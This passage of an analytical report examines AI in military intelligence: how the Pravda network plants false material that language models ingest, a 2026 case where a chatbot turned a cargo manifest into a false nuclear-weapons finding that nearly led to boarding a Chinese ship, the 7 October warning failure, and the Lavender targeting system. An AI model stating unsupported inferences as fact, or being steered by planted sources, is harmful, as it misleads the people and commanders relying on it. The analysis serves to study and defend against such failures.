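Under either rule, doubling the number of sources makes the system more useful but also more exposed to false material, as Bresnick and Probasco argue. But moving from five sources without a cross-check to ten sources with one keeps nearly all the true reports and cuts the false ones by more than half. An armed force can therefore use extra data to make a system safer if it also tightens the rule and the sources are independent.

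The Pravda network doesn't meet that last condition, because its sites copy the same material. If an opponent who plants a report on one site automatically gets it onto a second, the two-source rule gives almost no protection. If one report doubles the odds that a claim is true, ten independent reports multiply the odds by 1,024, but ten copies of the same report only double them. The system therefore has to count original sources instead of pages. Centrum.cz reports that journalists found 80 percent of the German Pravda site's sources were channels on the messaging service Telegram. Tracing the site's articles back would therefore often reveal the copying.

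Source vetting is simpler, and GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. Such a list would stop the crudest cases, but The Decoder notes that new Pravda addresses quickly replace blocked ones. The network's claims also reach more reputable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that some Wikipedia articles and user-written notes on X posts cite the network. A list of approved sources is harder to get around, but it excludes the local residents and small news sites that are often the first to report an attack.

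An armed force could go further and cut its system off from open sources altogether. This would close the easiest route for planting false material, but the force would lose much of its information about civilians. Krohley points out that military planners have come to depend on online sources for that information. The system could also still contain false material. A commercial language model learned from the public web before the military installed it, and a closed archive can hold forged documents, staged radio traffic and pictures that a contractor labelled wrongly. Users may also trust such an archive too much because outsiders can't write to it directly.

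Krohley wants soldiers and researchers in the field to supply structured reports of what they see, so that analysts can check the AI's output against them. He offers no test of how much this would improve accuracy, and nobody can station observers everywhere. His proposal is most useful where a wrong answer could lead to an attack and someone can reach the place in time.

Comparing different kinds of sources is probably the best protection, since a false report on a website can't alter a radar image. But an opponent can set out a dummy launcher and publish a report that a launcher has arrived there. A photograph of the site would then appear to confirm the report independently, even though the same opponent had arranged both the dummy and the report.

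## The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026

An AI analysis system can mislead its users even when no opponent has planted false information. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were about to board the ship when officials discovered that an analyst had taken the claim from a chatbot. CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which draws on four unnamed sources. The many outlets that picked up the story mostly retell this article, so all the coverage counts as one account.

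### From a manifest to a boarding party

The analyst, at a special operations command, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. That intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

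All four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. These counts come from CNN paragraphs reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped produce it, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

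The evidence that the military prepared to board the ship is fairly good, since several people described it. The evidence about what passed between the analyst and the chatbot is weaker, because CNN doesn't indicate how many of its sources knew about that. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. A boarding would have been a serious incident, but nobody knows how China would have responded.

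### What remains unknown

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so the distinction may not matter much. There are several candidates. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* mentions a reported deal in February 2026 for military use of the chatbot Grok, and a partnership in May with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

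The retellings disagree about how the chatbot got its intelligence, which could help identify the kind of system it was. Hindustan Times says the chatbot itself drew on signals intelligence in government holdings, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it a mix of secret and open material. A chatbot that could search secret holdings was almost certainly running on a government network. An analyst could paste text into any chatbot, though doing so with secret material would be a serious security breach. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a close Romanian rendering of CNN's article, agrees with Hindustan Times, which makes a government system more likely.

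The ship's real cargo and destination are also unknown, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). If the ship was carrying industrial equipment of a kind that nuclear programmes also buy, the chatbot had exaggerated a reasonable suspicion, but if it was carrying rice, the chatbot had invented the suspicion. A source called the report "entirely false", which fits either case.

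TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. It is also not known why officials re-examined it. If the military reviews the evidence before every boarding, a safeguard worked, although very late. But if one officer just happened to find the claim odd, the next false report may get through.

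Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the episode, telling The Daily Beast for its article *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the false report, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Two House Democrats cited the near-miss in a letter to President Trump about his own use of chatbots and requested a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations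 questioned by House duo*. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, collects reactions from Chinese analysts, but these are not a government statement.

### How a guess became a finding

The chatbot's answer went beyond its evidence. Pumps, valves and metal tubes have many harmless uses, so a manifest can rarely show that a cargo is meant for a weapons programme. Suppose that one in 10,000 cargo ships in the region carries nuclear weapons components. Suppose also that 90 percent of those ships, and 2 percent of harmless ones, list something that such a programme could use. The probability that a ship with a suspicious manifest is really carrying such components is then

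(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.45 percent.

An analyst could fairly write that the manifest lists items with possible nuclear uses, but writing that the ship is carrying nuclear components states as fact something with about a one in 220 chance of being true. An intercepted message could justify the stronger claim, but even to raise that chance to 50%, the message would have to be about 220 times more probable if the ship were carrying nuclear components than if it were not.

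Language models are prone to this kind of leap because they learn to produce plausible text. In wartime, "nuclear" is a plausible word to find near "Iran" and "secret shipment", even if the manifest lists nothing nuclear. A model can express doubt, but the fluency of a sentence isn't evidence that the sources support it. A model can also make this mistake when its sources are accurate.

After the analyst used AI to format the report, the chatbot's answer looked like an intelligence finding, and officials had to investigate to discover that AI was involved. It is unclear whether the analyst left out the chatbot's role on purpose, forgot to mention it, or used a template with no place for it.

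Readers then trusted the report because it looked normal. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes its format as one military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. This habit made sense when producing such a document took time and training. Suppose specialists once reviewed 90 percent of reports in this format. If AI lets analysts double the number of reports and no one reviews the additional ones, the reviewed share falls to 45 percent, but every report looks as trustworthy as before.

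This is an unusual form of automation bias, because most of the people who relied on the machine's output didn't know it came from a machine. Training officers to be sceptical of chatbots would not have helped them, because nothing in the report showed that it came from one.

### How a false finding can confirm itself

If nobody catches a false report, it can later be mistaken for independent evidence of its own claim. Suppose a headquarters includes the ship in its daily summary, and a naval unit that reads the summary starts a tracking file headed "suspected nuclear cargo". A week later, another analyst asks a chatbot about the ship. The chatbot retrieves the original report, the summary and the tracking file, and answers that three documents from different organisations point to a nuclear cargo, when all three come from one chatbot's guess. Even if the first analyst has withdrawn the original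 by then, the other two may still be in the archive.

Nobody has reported that the claim about the Chinese ship spread in this way, but the press coverage shows how easily one source can be counted as two. In CNN's article, one source called the report "entirely false" and also said that it "almost started a war". The Indian Express and TechRadar attribute the second remark to a different source, so a reader who compared these articles without checking CNN's would count one source too many.

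Two analysts can also reach the same wrong conclusion without copying each other if they use the same model. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article whose author expects many US agencies to rely on the same models and overlapping data. If each of two analysts misjudges a manifest 5 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about the same manifest once in 400 cases. If both ask the same chatbot the same question and accept its answer, they could both be wrong as often as once in 20. Their commander would feel more confident because two offices agreed.

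### The Yinhe in 1993

US intelligence had wrongly accused a Chinese ship long before chatbots existed. In the summer of 1993 the US government claimed that the Yinhe, a container ship bound for the Gulf, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, and the ship spent weeks at sea while the two governments argued. It then docked at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi and Chinese officials searched the cargo with American experts present. They didn't find the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise.

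In both the Yinhe case and the 2026 case, Washington feared that a Chinese ship was or might be supplying an Iranian weapons programme, and nobody could see the cargo in question without opening containers. Analysts made this mistake about the Yinhe without AI, so the 2026 episode can't show that AI made such mistakes more frequent.

The 2026 error was also easier to correct. In 1993 the US government had accused China and defended the accusation for weeks, so it could not back down without embarrassment. In 2026 officials checked the claim before anyone had confronted China, so they could drop it quietly, and the public learned of it only months later. If the boarding had gone ahead, they would have lost that option within hours.

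### Speed, volume and who can write a report

CNN's sources stressed the change in speed most. According to Știrile ProTV, some experienced intelligence officials, including supporters of AI, told CNN that AI has put pressure on analysts to produce and share reports faster. One source said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". This is plausible, but nobody has published how long the analyst spent on the ship report or how long an analyst without a chatbot would have needed.

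The figures on volume are better. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, in five months. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy promises such tools to roughly three million people, so this is more than 40% of them. Users entered tens of millions of prompts, an average of between 8 and 75 each. Many were therefore probably trying the platform out rather than working with it every day, and the number of prompts could still rise a lot.

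When Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, he said it would let users "conduct deep research" and "format documents", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The analyst used AI for much the same two tasks, though it is not known whether the tool was GenAI.mil.

Intelligence staff in the field were already using chatbots. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes Marines aboard ships in the Pacific who used generative AI for the first time to sort foreign intelligence and alert their superiors to local threats. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described the agency's first intelligence report written without human involvement (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). He expects all of the agency's analytic platforms to have AI "co-workers"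 within two years.

The most important change may be that chatbots let non-specialists write convincing reports. Judging whether equipment belongs in a nuclear programme takes expertise that few analysts have. Without a chatbot, an analyst would probably have asked a specialist about a puzzling item on a manifest, and the specialist might have replied that breweries buy the same pump. A chatbot answers at once in the specialist's vocabulary, so the analyst can skip the conversation that might have exposed the mistake. CNN's account fits this explanation, but CNN didn't report the analyst's training or whether the analyst consulted anyone.

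Several sources told CNN that younger analysts in particular are used to these tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning. One also said the error was not an isolated case within the intelligence community. Neither claim came with figures, so we can't tell whether chatbots produce false findings more often than tired or hurried people do. Chatbots can also help people find errors, for example by comparing a draft with its sources and listing unsupported sentences.

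### Labels and source links

A label on AI-derived claims would have told readers at the start what officials learned only once aircraft were in the air. The label needs to be attached to individual claims. If agencies mark every report in which AI played any part, even correcting spelling, and the CIA's plans go ahead, nearly every report will soon carry the mark and readers will ignore it. A specific label, such as "A chatbot inferred the purpose of this cargo, and no specialist has reviewed the inference", is much harder to overlook.

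Linking each claim to the passage it rests on would have been more useful still. In an invented version of the ship report, a reader who followed the links would find this:

| Sentence in the report | Linked source | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| The ship left port on 3 March. | Port record | The date |
| It is carrying 40 vacuum pumps. | Manifest | 40 "industrial pumps", type not given |
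| Uranium enrichment plants use vacuum pumps. | Technical article | True, but so do many ordinary factories |
| The cargo is for a nuclear weapons programme. | None | Nothing |

The last row has no link, which shows that its inference is unsupported. In the second row, the chatbot changed "industrial pumps" to "vacuum pumps", which made the next sentence seem relevant. This error is smaller, but a label alone would not reveal it. Links also help after someone finds a mistake. If the daily summary and the tracking file both link to the original report, its author can find and correct them, and a later analyst can see that the three documents share one origin.

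Someone has to open each link, because a chatbot can attach a genuine document that doesn't support its sentence. Officers planning a boarding may not have clearance to read an intercepted message, so a cleared colleague would have to check it for them. If an opponent planted the document, whoever checks it will find text that fully supports the false claim.

Checking every link in every report would also use up much of the time that AI saves. The military could reserve the full check for claims that may lead to the use of force, and have someone other than the author do it. The Pentagon seems to lack a common rule for this. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying the output.

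The three senators wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No procedure can guarantee this, just as none could have guaranteed reports free of human error in 1993. A more modest rule would require someone to compare the manifest with the report before any aircraft takes off, and an inspector general could check whether people follow it.

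## The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the limits of automated warning

The report about the Chinese ship was a false alarm, but before the attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence failed to raise the alarm. Attackers led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border defences, killed about 1,200 people and abducted more than 250. Some former officers partly blame the army's enthusiasm for AI. The army's own inquiries attribute the failure mainly to a mistaken belief that Hamas didn't want a war.

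### The plan and the analyst

Israeli intelligence first learned of Hamas's invasion plan, known as Jericho Wall, in 2018 and obtained a more detailed version in May 2022, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. Most senior officers thought the plan was a guide to building up forces, not something Hamas would soon carry out. The army's Southern Command had prepared for, at worst, several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. The German broadcaster DW reports that Hamas had more than 60 attack routes.

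Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said he didn't know about Hamas's attack plan until after the attack. Shlomi Binder, the head of operations, was never briefed on it either, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*. Some officers who read the plan in the last year before the attack didn't know that its core dated from 2018, which mattered because a plan that an enemy has kept and refined for five years is more worrying than a new one.

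V., a non-commissioned officer in the signals-intelligence Unit 8200, noticed that Hamas was training for the plan. "It is no longer a plan only on paper," V. wrote to the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior officers, in an email quoted by the US research institute IDA. Only two or three fairly junior people in Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry it out. The army set up "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas, but at the end of September 2023 they largely agreed with the prevailing view.

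The Israeli army's first official account, published in February 2025, found that Hamas "systematically employed deception tactics" that made it look uninterested in a large war, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Investigators also concluded that mass protests at the border fence had given Hamas cover to plant explosives there. Israeli observers mistook the protests for ordinary unrest and the quiet that followed for restraint.

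### Five signs in one night

At least five signs reached Military Intelligence and Southern Command in the hours before the attack. Ynet's *October 7*, based on details that military censors cleared in November 2026, lists them:

- Dozens of SIM cards became active across Gaza.
- Rocket units moved in unusual ways.
- Anti-tank forces changed their positions.
- Senior Hamas officials behaved suspiciously.
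- Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military chief, entered an underground emergency shelter.

The SIM cards were Israeli, which suggested that their users expected to make calls inside Israel. According to an inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, as reported by Michigan Public (2025), its agents counted 45 of them but dismissed the sign because a similar number had become active a year earlier. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) agrees that earlier activations had turned out to be exercises, but reports that far more cards became active this time, over a wider area. If Israel Hayom is right, the agents had good reason to doubt the comparison they relied on.

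The other signs also had an innocent explanation. According to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting suggested that the government was considering killing Hamas leaders, so Hamas might have been preparing for an Israeli strike.

Officials assessed the signs one by one, which can hide a serious threat. Suppose that an attack follows one night in 3,650, or about once in ten years, and that each sign is five times as likely on that night as on any other. A single sign raises the probability of an attack from 0.03 percent to only 0.14 percent. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 5⁵, or 3,125, and raise the probability to 46 percent. But the signs may share a cause. Suppose that Hamas prepares for an Israeli strike on one night in a hundred and shows all five signs each time. Then, even if all five signs also precede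 every attack, the probability of an attack when they appear is below 3 percent.

Even a 3 percent chance would have justified some small precautions, but Halevi and the head of Southern Command didn't raise the alert level of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division. Officers worried that visible preparations would show Hamas what Israel had detected. The army's investigators concluded that it could have prepared better without exposing its sources, and that it would probably have gone on alert if a single authority had seen all the information.

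Much of the information was in the system but didn't cause alarm. Berman reports in *Netanyahu’s ex-military secretary lays out intel received in hours before Oct. 7* that the office of the prime minister's military secretary received a message at 3:55 a.m. that used the words "routine" and "not unusual" several times. An aide therefore let the secretary sleep.

An investigation by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, summarised in Arabic by the Egyptian outlet Elbalad (2026), found a more basic fault. One of Military Intelligence's main collection and warning systems was out of order from about 11:22 p.m. until 5:30 a.m., partly because the on-call technician was hard to reach. Some officials knew this, but others didn't and could mistake a lack of alerts for quiet in Gaza. The summary doesn't show that a working system would have detected the attack.

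### The case against AI

The most detailed claims about AI come from a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald. Three people told the newspaper that Unit 8200 had cut Arabic-language specialists, removed several leaders seen as resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that didn't work on data mining. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, had written a book predicting that technology could replace 80 percent of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years.

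These changes could have weakened warning in two ways. First, software can translate the words of a conversation but miss their meaning. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, for example, and the unit's system couldn't distinguish this from references to the fruit. Second, junior analysts had once been able to take a concern past their immediate superiors, but two former senior leaders said the emphasis on technology had eroded this "culture of warning". They said an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's battle plans couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

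| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence staff knew less about Hamas's language, culture and history than before | The army's inquiry | Official finding |
| Some people in the units believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists | Roni Numa, head of the Jericho Wall inquiry | Public remark |
| Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists | Three people interviewed by the Washington Post | Allegation |
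| 60 percent of the unit worked in technical roles, twice the share ten years earlier | One person interviewed by the Washington Post | Allegation |
| The focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise | Two former senior commanders | Opinion |

The official finding reported in Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) supports the complaint about lost expertise but doesn't attribute the loss to AI. Numa came closer to doing so when he said he was "very shocked" that serious people thought a machine could replace someone who understands the language and culture, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre*. But he was speaking at a museum event, and his remark doesn't establish how many specialists left or what warning they would have given.

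In November 2025, an expert committee led by retired general Sami Turgeman, which reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries, named six main causes of the army's failure. The summary published by Israel National News does not list AI among them. The committee said the army held high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if analysts had assessed it professionally. It also found that the army had not adequately investigated how it handled intelligence reports over the years, so AI could still have been a factor.

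Unit 8200's record counts against the simplest version of the claim. The unit obtained the detailed plan, and V., who worked there, understood it. The army had also failed to act on the 2018 version, years before Sariel took over. In one respect, Unit 8200 had too little automated collection. It deliberately didn't actively track lower-ranking Hamas members, so it missed the communications of hundreds of people preparing for the attack. Software might have noticed so many devices becoming active at once, although officers could have dismissed that as another exercise.

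Retired general Gershon Hacohen goes further. He told the Hebrew edition of Israel National News in November 2026 that more intelligence would not have changed the outcome, because the army didn't understand what kind of attack was possible and hadn't prepared for a defensive battle. "When the conception is wrong, warnings do nothing," he said. This fits the way officers treated the plan, but it is too strong as a general rule. People can hold a wrong belief through several warnings and still abandon it after a better one. Even if commanders expected only a small raid, an alert that night could have put more soldiers in position.

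On the public evidence, losing Arabic specialists probably made it harder to challenge the belief that Hamas was deterred, but nobody has shown that Israel would have foreseen the attack without its AI programme. The army now requires all intelligence personnel, including Unit 8200's cyber specialists, to study Arabic and Islamic culture, according to JNS's *IDF overhauls Arabic Islamic training after Oct 7 failures*. The unit has also sought more Arabic-speaking analysts, some of them to evaluate its AI systems, according to Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*. In October 2026 the chief of staff gave V. a certificate of appreciation.

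### Why a good model gives mostly false alarms

Large surprise attacks are rare, which would have been a problem even for a better model. Suppose a model gives one forecast a day and detects 90 percent of attacks, which happen once every ten years. The table shows how its false-alarm rate affects the value of an alarm.

| False-alarm rate on days without an attack | Expected false alarms in ten years | Share of alarms that are correct |
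|---|---|---|
| 5% | 182 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 36 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.025% | 1 | 50% |

If a model is right on 99 percent of quiet days, about 36 of its 37 alarms in ten years would still be false. Troops who cancel their leave every three months for nothing will soon stop taking the alarms seriously. For half the alarms to be correct, the model could raise only one false alarm in about eleven years. Testers would need several decades of records to confirm a rate that low, and Hamas's methods would change during that time.

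Developers would also have almost nothing to train the model on. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a CSET report by Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), notes that even events such as uprisings number in the hundreds at most, however many news reports and social media posts there are about them. Weather forecasters have vast amounts of data and well-understood physical laws, yet their predictions are reliable only about a week ahead. Human decisions follow no such laws, and nobody can directly observe an opponent's intentions. Simulated attacks are a poor substitute for real data, because someone has to decide in advance how the simulated enemy will behave.

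The available data is also skewed. Some opponents are better at avoiding surveillance or feeding it false signals, and a sensor that sends a lot of data can get too much weight. Israel's collection focused on Hamas's leaders and rockets. Earlier SIM-card activations had been exercises, so a model trained on them would have learned to treat activation as a sign of an exercise. Investigators later found that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice in 2022 and 2023. Israeli intelligence hadn't noticed, so a model trained on its records would have learned to treat those periods as quiet.

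An opponent can exploit a warning model by rehearsing the movements it will use in an attack until they seem normal. It then doesn't need to hide its preparations on the night of the attack. The model may be correctly calibrated for every earlier night and still assign the attack a very low probability.

Probasco and colleagues argue that when observations are scarce, traditional analysis can be more valuable than AI because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the situation. V. did this by comparing Hamas's training with the captured plan, but one success doesn't show how reliable such analysts are. To measure that, the army would have to count all their warnings, including forgotten false alarms.

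### Cheaper prediction and human judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war. They treat AI as a way to make predictions more easily. A prediction is useful only with good data and with judgement, by which they mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much. As predictions become easier to make and more common, data and judgement become more valuable. Both are hard to obtain in war, and an opponent has good reason to interfere with them.

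The alarm that is correct 2.4 percent of the time shows what judgement adds. If p is the probability of an attack, H the harm that a precaution would prevent and C its cost, the precaution is worthwhile when

p × H > C.

When p is 2.4 percent, acting is justified only if the harm it would prevent is at least 42 times the harm that acting would cause. Calling battalion commanders back from leave easily meets that condition if it could save many lives. A pre-emptive strike on Gaza might not, since it could start a war. A model can estimate p, but people have to decide how much weight to give cancelled leave, a soldier's death or an unnecessary war.

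Goldfarb and Lindsay don't claim that people judge well. Human judgement on 7 October was essential but poor. A commander who is certain that Hamas is deterred may reject the model's probability estimate.

Tests of AI forecasting on world events only partly address this problem. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Some questions came from a database of political violence. The superforecasters beat the best model, but newer models may have overtaken them. The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an attack happens on one day in 3,650, a forecaster who gives it a probability of zero every day misses it but still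 scores about 0.0003, which is almost perfect.

The test also doesn't cover surprise by a deceptive opponent. Each question specifies the event to consider, and nobody is trying to mislead the forecaster. Israeli officers had Hamas's attack plan but didn't seriously ask whether Hamas would carry it out that weekend.

AI might still help analysts ask such questions. Probasco and colleagues mention an IARPA programme to build software that challenges analysts' conclusions. Such a tool could have put the five signs on one page at two in the morning and listed an invasion among the possible explanations. But it would have had to do so even though several of the documents it was reading called the signs routine.

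## Lavender and the human check on machine-made target lists

After the attack of 7 October, the Israeli army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, including junior fighters it had not routinely tracked. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, quotes six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They say the army used an AI system called Lavender to look for these members, and that people barely checked the names before the air force bombed. The Israeli military disputes their account.

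### From a score to a target

The army trained Lavender on data about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The system learned which characteristics they shared, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, had described a similar machine in his 2021 book. His examples of suspicious characteristics included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing one's phone or address. It is unclear which characteristics Lavender itself used.

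Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, says in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers have examples of the people they want to find but no confirmed examples of anyone else. The model learns to tell people on the list of known militants from the rest of the population. A common version relies on the relation

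P(on the list | data) = c × P(militant | data),

where c is the share of all militants who are already on the list. This holds only if the listed militants are typical of the others. They probably weren't, because Israel knew much more about commanders than about foot soldiers. The method also gives developers no group of confirmed civilians on which to measure the false-alarm rate.

Someone then has to choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target. B., a senior officer, told Abraham that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people, which B. said was the peak. When the army defined an operative more broadly, the list filled up with police officers and civil defence workers, who carry out rescues.

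According to the officers, the army approved general use of the list about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, officers had to treat a name on the list much like an order and did not have to examine the intelligence behind it. For a suspected junior militant, they only confirmed that the target was a man, usually by his voice, before assessing how many civilians the strike might kill. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human".

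### The military's denial and later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, though he stressed that people make the final decisions. The statement about independent examination conflicts less with the officers' testimony, because it describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that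 the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, the choice of threshold mattered more than any one reviewer's haste. But they make this point in a footnote and give no other figure for the length of a review, whereas B. was describing his own work. His 20 seconds is best read as one officer's practice in the first weeks of the war.

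### What a 10 percent error rate means

An error rate of 10 percent in the listed names means a precision of 90 percent, which would be excellent for the detectors described earlier. But 3,700 of the 37,000 names would still be wrong, although that is only about one in 600 of the residents who were not militants.

If reviewers catch a fifth of the wrong names, they remove 740 and leave 2,960, and precision rises from 90 to 92 percent. How many people on the list the army attacked is not publicly known, so the 2,960 is not an estimate of people killed by mistake. It also excludes others in the same house. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

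The starting figure is also uncertain. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that nobody has independently audited it. If the sample contained 400 names, the true error rate could be 7 to 13 percent because of sampling error alone, or about 2,600 to 4,800 people.

The moving threshold could matter more. Suppose 20,000 people score above 80, and 5 percent of them are wrongly marked. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds another 17,000, of whom 16 percent are wrongly marked. The error rate for the whole list is now 10 percent, but someone in the second group is about three times as likely as someone in the first to be there by mistake. A sample taken before the change would have shown an error rate of 5 percent. It isn't clear which threshold the army was using when it took its sample.

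### Rescue workers, lookalikes and borrowed phones

Some errors began with the training labels. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. A model trained on the calls of rescue workers will flag other rescue workers. Checking a sample may not reveal this, because a checker who uses the same loose definition will mark a rescue worker as correct. The army's sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, so the names counted as correct could have included civilian government employees. If they made up a tenth of those 33,300 names, the number of wrong names would almost double, from 3,700 to 7,030.

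Other people's data merely resembled that of militants. The officers mentioned police, militants' relatives, and residents with the same name and nickname as an operative. A relative may call the same numbers as a militant and visit the same house without taking any part in the fighting.

War can also make ordinary behaviour look suspicious. Suppose that in peacetime 40 percent of militants and 1 percent of other residents had changed both phone and address within three months. A model trained on that data would multiply the odds that someone was a militant by 40 if they had made both changes. Once bombing has driven most of the population from their homes, the figures might be 80 and 60 percent, and the same behaviour should multiply the odds by only 1.3. Unless someone retrains the model, it will still multiply them by 40. This is distribution shift, as with the detectors in the snow. The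 only reported accuracy check took place too early to measure the effect of months of displacement.

According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because phones changed hands. An operative might give his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger, and the army would then bomb that person at home with his family. Sharing must have been common even before the war, when Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions, fewer than one for every two residents (Human Rights Watch, 2024). These errors may add to the 10 percent error rate, because checking whether a sample of named men belong to Hamas doesn't show who is carrying their phones on the night of a strike.

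A militant can also give his phone to someone else on purpose. This is among the easiest countermeasures, since he needs to know nothing about the model, only that someone may be tracking him. The army then loses track of the militant and gains a false target. Abraham's sources did not say how often, if ever, militants did this deliberately.

### Why a quick look adds so little

A reviewer who has only the data the machine used will usually agree with its choice. Suppose 90 percent of the people on the list are militants, and the reviewer notices that one person on it shares a chat group with a known militant, a link 20 times as common among militants as among other residents. The link adds little evidence, because the model put people on the list partly for having such links, so the people it marked wrongly tend to have them too. Multiplying the nine-to-one odds by 20 would therefore give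 too high a probability, above 99 percent. If 80 percent of the militants on the list and 75 percent of the others share such a group, the probability rises only from 90 to 90.6 percent, however long the reviewer studies the link.

Listening for a man's voice adds new evidence, but it catches a mistake only if the person on the phone is a woman. The check could remove a fifth of the wrong names only if a fifth of them belonged to women.

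TRT World's *How Israeli military's AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death* says the Washington Post investigation described a stronger check. Soldiers obtained live pictures of people inside their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures in the Lavender database. This can confirm that the right man is at home, but not that he belongs in the database.

| Mistake | Male-voice check | Face matched to the database | Evidence that would reveal it |
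|---|---|---|---|
| An operative's wife has his phone | Catches it | Catches it | Either check is enough |
| An operative's brother has his phone | Misses it | Usually catches it | A recent photograph |
| A man shares an operative's name | Misses it | Catches it if the picture on file shows the operative | Date of birth or family details |
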